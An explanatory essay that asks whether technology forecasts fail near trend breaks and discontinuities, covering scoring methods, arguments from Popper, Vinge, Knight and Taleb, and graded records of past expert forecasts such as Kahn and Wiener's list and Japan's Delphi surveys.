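# Does forecasting accuracy collapse near technological inflection points?

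## What counts as an inflection point, and how is a forecast scored?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and processes will be able to do, what they will cost, and when people will invent or adopt them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates it as a structured discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Forecasters have since relied mostly on expert opinion and on extending past trends. A recurring complaint is that their forecasts are accurate while a technology follows its past trend but fail when the trend changes, which is when people most need them.

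The complaint that forecasting accuracy collapses near inflection points may well be right, but it combines several claims. Forecast errors grow with time even when nothing unusual happens, and an inflection point adds errors of its own. The claim that nobody could have foreseen the inflection point is much stronger than either of these. Separating the three requires a definition of an inflection point and a way to score forecasts.

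### Inflection points, trend breaks and discontinuities

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. The usual example in technology is the S-curve of adoption. Suppose the ratio of households with some device to households without it doubles every year. Ownership then runs 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%. The yearly gains are roughly 9, 13, 17, 17, 13 and 9 percentage points, rising until half the households own the device and falling after that. The inflection point is at 50%, where growth is fastest. Nothing surprising happens there, because the same rule produces the whole series.

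In common speech, "inflection point" means nearly the opposite, the time when progress takes off. A steady exponential such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has no inflection point, although someone watching it on an ordinary graph may always feel that the takeoff has just begun. On a logarithmic scale, the ownership series has no inflection point either, because it bends downward throughout. When people say that forecasts fail at inflection points, they nearly always mean trend breaks or discontinuities.

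A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress on a measured quantity. For example, a quantity that doubled every two years until 2010 and has doubled every year since has a trend break in 2010. It has no jump, because its 2010 value is still on the old trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years before the printing press to 43 years soon after it.

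A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than ten years. If the old trend had been 20 units a year, the same jump would have been a five-year discontinuity, too small to record. The measure therefore depends on how slow the earlier trend was as well as on how good the invention is.

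A sudden jump and a change in the rate of progress can happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor raised the record temperature for superconductivity by an amount that would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate, and the rate rose at about the same time from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

### Scoring numbers, probabilities and ranges

The claim that forecasting collapses near breaks is about accuracy, so testing it requires numbers. The National Research Council argued that whether decision makers can act on a forecast is a better measure of its success than accuracy, which is a reasonable view for someone commissioning a forecast.

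For quantities such as cost, the natural measure is the log error, which is the logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. A forecast of 100 when 200 occurs has a log error of ln(200/100) = 0.69. A forecast of 200 when 100 occurs has a log error of −0.69, so forecasts of half and double the outcome count as equally wrong. As percentages of the outcome, the same errors would be 50% and 100%. Logarithms also suit quantities that change by large factors. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of cost trends in 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond (2015) noted that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, to 82 cents. An error of one dollar would have been negligible at the start of that series but larger than the price itself by the end.

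Yes-or-no events need a different score, and the standard one is the Brier score. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. (Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the 1950 scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.) Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. For example, someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 30% and 0.30 by stating zero.

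A single terrible score is weak evidence that a forecaster misjudged the odds. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty events should expect one of them to happen, and will score 0.9025 on that event even if the odds were exactly right. Many forecasts are needed to assess calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the stated chance was higher, but the high forecasts were far too confident.

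Coverage is the same idea for ranges. If a forecaster gives ten 80% ranges and five contain the outcome, coverage is 50% against a stated 80%. Small samples can mislead, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer of ten right about 12% of the time by chance, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. Width also matters, because a range from zero to infinity would always contain the outcome. *Evaluating a prediction interval*, a forecasting tutorial, warns that poorly fitting models tend to give ranges that are too wide, while complex models tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

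None of these scores measures whether the forecaster added anything. Testing that requires a comparison with a naive forecast, which follows a mechanical rule and needs no insight. If a price fell from 111 to 100 last year, a drop of about 10%, the "no change" rule gives 100 for next year and the "trend continues" rule gives 90. Such rules are harder to beat than they sound. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than "no change".

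Skill is the improvement over the naive forecast. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as that improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. Ten of Brier's rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the 1950 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%. Some analysts prefer the ratio of the two errors, as in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), where a value below 1 means the forecaster beat the benchmark.

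### What would count as a collapse

With these measures, "accuracy collapses near a break" turns into three tests:

- Errors grow more than the longer forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) alone explains.
- Coverage falls well below the stated level.
- Skill over naive forecasts disappears.

The horizon test needs a yardstick for ordinary growth in error, and Farmer and Lafond supply one. They used hindcasts: they put themselves at a past date, fitted a trend using only the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with what followed. Their trend rule takes the latest cost and assumes that the average yearly change of the recent past will continue, with random shocks on top. Under that model the expected squared log error, in units of the technology's own year-to-year variance, is

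(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes behind the trend estimate. The τ term comes from shocks piling up year after year. The τ²/m term comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, which does more damage the further one extends the line. The factor in front allows for having to estimate the size of the noise too.

With m = 5, their usual choice, the formula gives 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten. The typical error scales with the square root of these values, so it grows smoothly and is five times as large at ten years as at one. For a technology whose yearly cost changes scatter by about 10% around the trend, the typical log error is about 0.15 at one year and 0.77 at ten. The forecast of 100 when 200 occurred has a log error of 0.69, which would be ordinary at ten years but far larger than typical at one.

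This yardstick is slightly looser for real data, because Farmer and Lafond found that good years for cost reduction tend to follow good years. Moderate momentum of this kind (θ = 0.5 in their model) makes error grow about 6.4-fold rather than fivefold. Their data also include some breaks, which they left in.

A forecaster can show skill at a break despite huge errors, because skill is measured against the naive forecast, which fails as well. Suppose the old trend points to 100, a forecaster expects 150, and the outcome is 400. The forecaster has a large log error of 0.98, but the trend's is 1.39, so the forecaster's skill is about 29%. In quiet times, a trend may be so regular that nobody can improve on it, and skill is near zero even though everyone is nearly right. A full collapse means failing all three tests. Large errors with some skill left are a milder failure, because the forecast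 is still more useful than the trend.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that hindcast errors for a single technology are not independent. Twenty forecasts that all miss because of the same break are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Before, during and after

When a forecast was made also matters. "Before" forecasts were made before the break about dates beyond it, so a 2008 forecast about 2010 does not test anyone's ability to see past a break in 2010. "During" forecasts were made while the break was unfolding, and "after" forecasts were made once the new trend was visible.

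The invented quantity with a break in 2010 shows why the distinction matters. Its value is 1 in 2008, and a forecaster extends the latest established trend six years ahead.

| Forecast | Trend in use | Forecast value | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 2008 for 2014 | doubles every two years | 8 | 32 | 1.39 |
| During: 2011 for 2017 | doubles every two years | 32 | 256 | 2.08 |
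| After: 2014 for 2020 | doubles every year | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0 |

The worst forecast is the one in the middle row, made after the break. It does worse than the 2008 forecast because two of the six years in the 2008 forecast still belonged to the old trend, while none in the 2011 forecast did. A forecaster who has noticed the change by 2011 can do much better, so the practical question is how soon anyone can notice it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes one convention, in which researchers generally start a new, faster trend at the third data point, since one fast step might be a fluke. That takes a few years with yearly data, but it would take lifetimes with the book production figures, which come every fifty or a hundred years.

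### Two traps

A trend break is by definition a departure from trend, so a forecast that only extends the trend must miss it. A chart of extrapolations failing at breaks is therefore no evidence about forecasting ability. The informative cases are forecasts that draw on other information, such as laboratory results, investment plans or signs of an approaching physical limit.

The size of the failure also depends on which curve the analyst uses as the trend. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities of more than ten years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed a linear or exponential trend, but none when it assumed a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

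Selection by surprise is harder to avoid. People look back at forecasts when something startling has happened, so the cases they examine are ones that forecasters failed to anticipate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this distorts comparisons between forecasters. It simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. This was a large exaggeration, since only one outcome in twenty exceeded 1.64. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was lower, at 1.16.

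This happens because very high outcomes are mostly ones where the unpredictable part happened to be high. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extreme forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect disappears when the predictable part is large enough, so it is strongest in fields where foresight is weak, plausibly including technology. The perfect forecaster's error also rose from 0.64 across the full set to 1.35 in the extreme cases, so error can double among surprising cases even when forecasters make no mistakes.

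The remedy is to sort forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping similar predictions and averaging the outcomes in each group. For technology, that would mean collecting every forecast that gave a breakthrough a 5% chance, including the many forgotten because no breakthrough came, and checking whether about one in twenty of the predicted breakthroughs happened. For forecasts that state a full set of probabilities, Lerch and colleagues also tested scores that emphasize high outcomes but still count cases where nothing extreme happened, and these scores again ranked the perfect forecaster first. They saw no obvious equivalent for forecasts that give only a single number, as many old technology forecasts do.

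Complete collections of that kind are rare. AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and its researchers describe the resulting set as heavily skewed toward large discontinuities. The set is useful for learning what breaks look like, but it cannot by itself show how often they happen or how accurate forecasters are in general. Answering those questions requires comparing forecasts around a break with forecasts over the same horizon from quiet periods and with forecasts of breaks that never happened.

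## Why might forecasting fail near a break?

Long before anyone scored technology forecasts in bulk, philosophers and economists argued that some forecasts must fail. Their stronger arguments would hold even for a forecaster with unlimited data, while the weaker ones show only that anyone who extends past trends will miss a change in them.

### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against Marxism and other theories that claimed to have found laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, quotes its preface's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Popper defended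 by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible, such as an economic theory's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument rules out prediction only to the extent that events depend on new knowledge. But the subject of technology forecasting is largely new knowledge, so the argument applies to much of it.

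Popper also accepted that this short argument is not a logical proof. His proof, published in 1982, concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This does not rule out forecasting when a laboratory will get a device working, because the forecaster does not have to produce the laboratory's results in advance.

*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), a philosophy blog post from the University of Turku, separates two versions of the argument, one about concepts and one about evidence. The first, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is that predicting a radically new concept would require spelling it out, which would already be inventing it. The second is that if a theory implies a surprising fact that nobody yet believes, nobody yet has enough reason to believe the theory, and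 once someone establishes the fact, it is too late to predict it.

The argument that forecasts fail because we have no evidence about what follows a break rules out too much, since other facts can give us reason to trust a theory. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the periodic table to predict an unknown element resembling aluminium, and in 1875 a chemist discovered that element, now called gallium.

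The argument that forecasters lack the necessary concepts is stronger, but it applies only to detailed forecasts. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* correctly points out that someone predicting the general theory of relativity in 1901 would have needed Einstein's equations to say what the theory was. But astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and someone in 1901 could have bet that a new theory of gravity would explain the difference within twenty years. That bet would have been correct, even though it didn't describe the new theory.

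Some famous forecasts failed even though the necessary concepts already existed. The chemist Frederick Soddy had already speculated about atomic bombs when Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, judged it highly improbable that there was much subatomic energy to tap. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, described a "normality bias" in science forecasting, in which really new ideas tend to look bizarre beforehand. This bias is a weakness of forecasters, and better ones might overcome it.

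Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* raises the more basic objection that Popper's middle step is true by definition, because he takes future knowledge to mean what people will know later and do not know now. A professor could likewise say that students cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that history gives good reason to expect more surprises. But if the case rests on history, the number and size of those surprises have to be measured.

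### Predicting progress without predicting discoveries

The main reply to Popper is that a forecaster may be able to predict the overall rate of progress, or roughly when a capability will arrive, without knowing what the discoveries will be. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to build it. Farmer and Lafond's trend rule likewise forecasts a technology's future cost from its past costs, without any information about the inventions that will lower it.

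Forecasting can work because many small surprises average out. Suppose a hundred teams each have a 10% chance every year of finding an improvement that cuts a product's cost by 1%. About ten will succeed in a typical year, so the cost will fall by about 10%. In roughly three years out of four, between seven and thirteen teams will succeed. Nobody can name the successful teams or describe their improvements in advance, but the total is fairly predictable.

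Now suppose there is only one team, with a 10% chance each year of a discovery that cuts the cost by 63%. Average progress is the same on a logarithmic scale, but it all comes in the few years when the team makes a discovery. The reply to Popper is much weaker in this case, because the average rate gives a forecaster the odds of a discovery in any given year and very little else. The ceramic superconductor of 1987, worth 140 years of earlier progress, looks more like the single-team case than the hundred-team case.

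The reply also applies only when there is a quantity to extrapolate. In 1850, for example, there were no transistor prices from which to draw a trend. It also works less well for predicting an invention's effects than its date, because the effects depend on what the invention is. A physicist in 1900 who correctly guessed the decade in which people would release nuclear energy would still not have known whether to expect power stations, bombs or both.

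People can know some things about research even when they cannot know its results in advance. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* gives the example of expensive fusion experiments. Their backers cannot know whether fusion will be commercially useful, but they can have good grounds for expecting to find out from the experiments.

### Minds greater than ours

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a version of the argument about one particular break, the creation of intelligence greater than any human's. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected technology to create such intelligence, which would then speed up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligence. Vinge called this a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science fiction writers already felt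 "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge thought people could not foresee what would follow the break, but he was willing to estimate when it would come. Relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Even the forecast date depended on how much hardware a mind requires. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons computed far more than most people believed, in which case the gap could be as large as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take 15 years and the larger one 50. The date would therefore be uncertain by 35 years even if the hardware trend held perfectly.

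The best argument that forecasting fails near a break resembles Popper's. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A worse player therefore cannot predict a better player's exact moves. But Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and that greater intelligence makes actions harder to predict but their final outcome easier to predict. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a passenger who cannot guess which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport but is confident of getting there.

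An observer can predict the outcome this way only if they know the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. An observer who does not know a superhuman system's goal, or who faces several such systems with conflicting goals, may be unable to predict even the outcome.

In a 1998 email discussion, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) brought the idea of a wall closer to a testable claim by asking whether forecasts about 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, if made in 1998 than if made in 1898. His correspondent said "essentially, yes", because after a singularity one could safely exclude only what contradicted the laws of physics. Hanson answered that a forecast can become more accurate without safely excluding anything. For instance, raising the probability of something that does happen from 50% to 60% improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. Two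 months later, Hanson (1998) reported in *Singularity* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Vinge's refined phrase was "qualitatively less understandable", which implies larger errors after the break but not a complete loss of skill.

### Futures without usable probabilities

The economist Frank Knight worried more about outcomes whose odds are unknown than about outcomes nobody could describe in advance. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he observed that a champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no record from which to estimate the odds, because each such decision is too unlike the others. Knight called the first problem risk and the second uncertainty. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes listed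 the obsolescence of a new invention among the matters whose probability cannot be calculated.

John Kay and Mervyn King argued in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that people often cannot list the possible futures, let alone judge how likely each one is, and that assigning them probabilities gives a false impression of knowledge.

Enough scored forecasts would show whether the probabilities people assign to technological events are informative. If technological futures had no usable probabilities, forecasters' Brier scores would be no better than those of someone who always gave the same probability, and events that forecasters rated at 80% would happen no more often than events they rated at 20%. Consistent skill across many questions would refute the claim that questions of that kind have no usable probabilities.

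It would not answer Kay and King's best point, however, because nobody can score a question that nobody thought to ask. A forecaster with a perfect record on the computer industry questions of 1985 might never have been asked about the web. A partial remedy is to count how often the most important development of a decade was missing from forecasters' lists from its start. That would give a rough frequency for unlisted surprises, but it would not identify the next one.

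### Rare events with large effects

Nassim Taleb argued in *The Black Swan* (2007) that rare events with enormous effects dominate history, and that people explain them afterwards as if they had been foreseeable. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, gave three reasons why forecasters usually cannot say how uncertain they are. Forecast errors depend on one another and vary in spread. Unexpected events can have large effects. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so it is unclear which probability model to use.

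Rain in Amsterdam was their example of uncertainty that statistical models describe well. It rained on 50.6% of 13,648 days, and predicting the same weather as the day before was right 69.4% of the time. The errors closely matched the theoretical pattern. Daily changes in the Dow Jones stock index fit a bell curve much less well. Of 29,339 changes between 1900 and 2007, 184 were more than four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average, compared with about two expected under a bell curve.

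Past data can also understate how large extreme changes can be. Kurtosis, which measures how heavily extreme values weigh in a data set, was 1.89 for the Dow's daily changes in the 1970s and 68.84 in the 1980s, which included the 1987 crash. Makridakis and Taleb also mention the Argentine currency, which was frozen for a decade and showed almost no volatility before making one large jump.

This is strong evidence against using a bell curve and weaker evidence against estimating uncertainty at all. The 184 extreme days were about one trading day in 160, which is still a usable frequency. The changing spread is a more serious problem. The standard deviation of daily changes was 1.85% in the 1930s and 0.65% in the 1960s, so a frequency from one decade could be badly wrong for another.

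Technological progress may be concentrated in rare jumps, like changes in the Dow, rather than spread more evenly, like rainfall. Suppose a technology improves by 5% in most years but has a 2% chance each year of a tenfold jump. In a fifty-year span with one jump, the jump supplies about half of all the progress on a logarithmic scale. Yet two-thirds of twenty-year records would contain no jump. A forecaster whose record contains no jump might give an 80% range for ten years ahead that allows only for ordinary variation. There is an 18% chance of at least one jump in that time, so the range would contain the outcome only about 65% of the time. Pooling the records of many similar technologies would reveal the 2% chance, but not which technology was about to jump.

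### When the average shifts

Jordan argued in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) that trend forecasts are unreliable because forecasters do not know the conditions on which a trend depends. In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a more exact account, in which forecasts fail badly mainly when the average level or growth rate of a series shifts after the forecaster has fitted the model.

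A simple trend equation shows why:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + g + ε(t)

Here y is the logarithm of some measure of performance, g is its average yearly growth, and ε is a random shock that averages zero. In year T, the forecast for h years ahead is y(T) + h × g. If nothing changes, the error is the sum of h shocks, which also averages zero. If growth shifts to a new rate g* immediately after year T, the average error becomes

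h × (g* − g)

The invented quantity with a break in 2010 went from g = 0.35 to g* = 0.69. If its yearly shocks are typically about 0.10, the shift contributes an error of 0.35 after one year, more than three times a typical shock. After six years the shift contributes 2.08, while the accumulated shocks are typically about 0.24. The errors from the shift all have the same sign and continue until the forecaster changes g.

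Using a wrong model is much less harmful by itself. For example, growth might also depend on research spending, which the forecaster ignores. As long as spending fluctuates around a steady average, g already includes its average effect. The forecasts are noisier than they could be, but they are right on average, and the forecaster can estimate the noise from past errors. If average spending doubles, g shifts and the forecasts fail. Another forecaster whose model included spending, and who knew about the increase, might see no break. Whether a forecaster faces a break therefore depends partly on the model they use.

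*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) concludes that when averages are stable, the average outcome given the available information is an unbiased forecast with the smallest expected squared error, even if that information is incomplete. This is no longer guaranteed when averages shift unexpectedly, so a forecaster can use everything known at the time correctly and still be wrong in the same direction year after year.

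The main evidence for this account comes from economics. Hendry and Mizon (2012) noted that most central banks rely on structural models, which represent how an economy works, and that almost none of these models forecast the 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed. Models of British output made large errors in the recession, even though they had fitted the previous fifty years well.

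A break in one series need not ruin forecasts of another, even a closely related one. British output fell by 6% in 2008–09, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, unemployment had risen from 7% to 10% when output fell by 2%. A model based on the gap between real interest rates and economic growth forecast unemployment well through the 2008–09 recession, plausibly because lower interest rates offset the fall in growth.

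Clements and Hendry explain why forecasts fail after a shift, but they do not settle whether anyone could have foreseen it. How forecasters might detect and correct for a shift is a separate problem. Makridakis and Taleb argued that statistical models cannot predict turning points, while human judgment, which might, is generally less accurate than the models. They cited a review of 136 studies in which mechanical prediction generally matched or beat expert judgment. But those studies covered settings such as medicine and education, where similar cases recur and people can use them to build a rule. The studies are therefore weak evidence about whether models or experts do better when a technology changes course.

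### Three grades of unpredictability

Each of these arguments supports one of three conclusions: that a break is unpredictable in principle, that forecasters can predict how often breaks occur but not when, or that the break was predictable and forecasters missed it. Different conclusions can apply to the date, size and content of the same break.

The exact content of a radically new concept and the exact moves of a much better player are unpredictable in principle. Outside such cases, unpredictability in principle is hard to demonstrate. AI Impacts gives the physical example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks the ball is hitting. Even if measurements could be made a thousand times finer, predictions would extend only about four bounces further. Nobody has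 a comparable calculation for inventions. The best available evidence that inventions are unpredictable in principle would be a long record in which no forecaster, however well informed, beat the base rate (the plain historical frequency), and in which forecasts did not improve as the event approached. Repeated success by the same people or the same method would be evidence against it, but a single lucky forecast would not.

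Forecasters may be able to estimate how often Taleb's rare events happen even if they can't predict when. Knight, Kay and King would doubt that the frequency is stable enough to use, but data can test this. If each of fifty technologies has an independent 2% chance of a break every year, we should expect about twenty breaks in twenty years, and a count below 11 or above 29 would be surprising. If an estimate from one period gave roughly the right count in the next, that would be evidence that the frequency is stable enough to use. It would be evidence against this if the frequency drifted, or if breaks came in clusters because one cause, such as cheap computing, had disrupted many trends at once. If some forecasters could reliably pick out the technologies about to break, the timing would be partly predictable too.

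To show that forecasters missed a predictable break, a historian needs evidence from before the break, such as a written forecast that gave reasons. That kind of evidence must also have been less common among technologies that had no break. Suppose that 10 of 100 technologies had a break, and that a warning sign appeared in 8 of those 10 beforehand, but also in 72 of the 90 that stayed on trend. Of the 80 technologies with the sign, 8 had a break. That is 10%, the same rate as for all 100 technologies, so the sign would not have helped forecasters predict a break.

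## How accurate are technology forecasts in ordinary times?

A forecast that misses badly near an inflection point may be no worse than technology forecasts usually are. Researchers have measured typical accuracy by grading old expert predictions and by testing trend rules on historical cost data. Both records cover long periods that include some inflection points, so they show average accuracy rather than accuracy in periods without any.

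### Grading old predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook extract, gives the results for 18 areas of technology. In the median area, 45% of forecasts were right. Accuracy ranged from 18% of 22 forecasts in housing to 78% of 18 in new materials. With so few forecasts in each area, luck probably explains part of that spread.

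Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people did.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% passed, meaning their average rating was "Okay" or better. The best forecasts included widespread business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

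The list looks worse when the forecasters' confidence is taken into account. Kahn and Wiener also named 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave probabilities between one in six and five in six. Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, infers that they must have thought each of the main hundred more than 83% likely. If they had given each one 90%, with 45% coming true, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser adds that much of the wording was vague, and that without a poll of other experts from 1967 it is hard to tell how obvious the forecasts looked at the time.

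About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts passed, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright suggested that the steady gains and falling costs of computing were already visible in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Such a gap would rarely arise by chance, but Kott and Perconti thought the reasons for it were far from obvious.

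An average of 0.76 over 20 to 30 years is impressive, but the grading was generous. A technology counted if anyone in any advanced country had tested a complete version, put one on sale or used one experimentally by 2020, however early. The list also includes one forecast that combat aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that they would not. The score rose to 81% when Kott and Perconti counted every forecast that was at least half true, and to 89% when they counted every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research. They did not count important technologies that arrived by 2020 but that the forecasts missed, and those omissions matter most to anyone worried about surprises.

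Japan has an unusually long official record of technology forecasts. Since 1971 it has surveyed experts roughly every five years on hundreds of possible advances over the following thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that twelve panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to be at least partly realised.

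Most of those successes were only partial. In *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, reports that twenty years after the first survey, graders considered 28% of its topics fully realised and 36% partly realised. For the fifth survey, the figures were 10% and 58%. The institute notes that later surveys had more topics about widespread adoption, which are hard to judge and often get a partial grade.

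The institute's newer check, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (未来工学研究所, 2023), covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% were at least partly realised. Its criteria allowed a partial grade when a topic was poorly defined but had happened to some extent, so vague wording could raise a forecaster's score. The earlier panels could be lenient too. In 2009 they graded artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process as partly realised, which the experts of 1992 had expected in 2017.

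Yokoo found the highest shares of full or partial success in fields close to human life, such as medicine and the environment. Information technology did well when only full successes were counted, while transport and energy did poorly on both measures. Some computing forecasts failed because a better alternative displaced the predicted technology. For example, the experts of 1992 expected a worldwide network of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. Other advances came sooner than expected. Thirteen topics from the 1992 survey were at least partly realised more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. Yokoo blames the use of the median answer, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority.

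Studies that compare predicted dates with actual ones, which the Japanese panels did not do, report much lower success. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allows longer forecasts a larger error. Quantitative methods predicted timing best, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point.

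*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, did not find that steep decline. It applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of these, 34% succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Because the allowed error grows with the horizon, this nearly constant success rate means that typical errors in dates grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. The 14% may therefore reflect the particular forecasts in the earlier sample, which excluded horizons over 20 years as outliers.

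The follow-up's results are less certain than its sample size suggests because many outcomes are unknown. Researchers had 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could establish what happened for only 435, of which 152 succeeded. The success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20%, if all the others failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded. The comparison of methods is also weak. Trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert judgment 16%, but all 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some were also hard to interpret, such as the forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, when they had already had the bazooka since 1942.

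| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average expert rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Yokoo | Five Japanese surveys | Fully or partly realised | About 70% |
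| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with dates | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. For example, if a 1996 forecast said a weapon would exist in 2020 and an army fielded it in 2005, the forecast would get full marks because the technology existed by 2020. But it would fail the 30% rule, which requires the weapon to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

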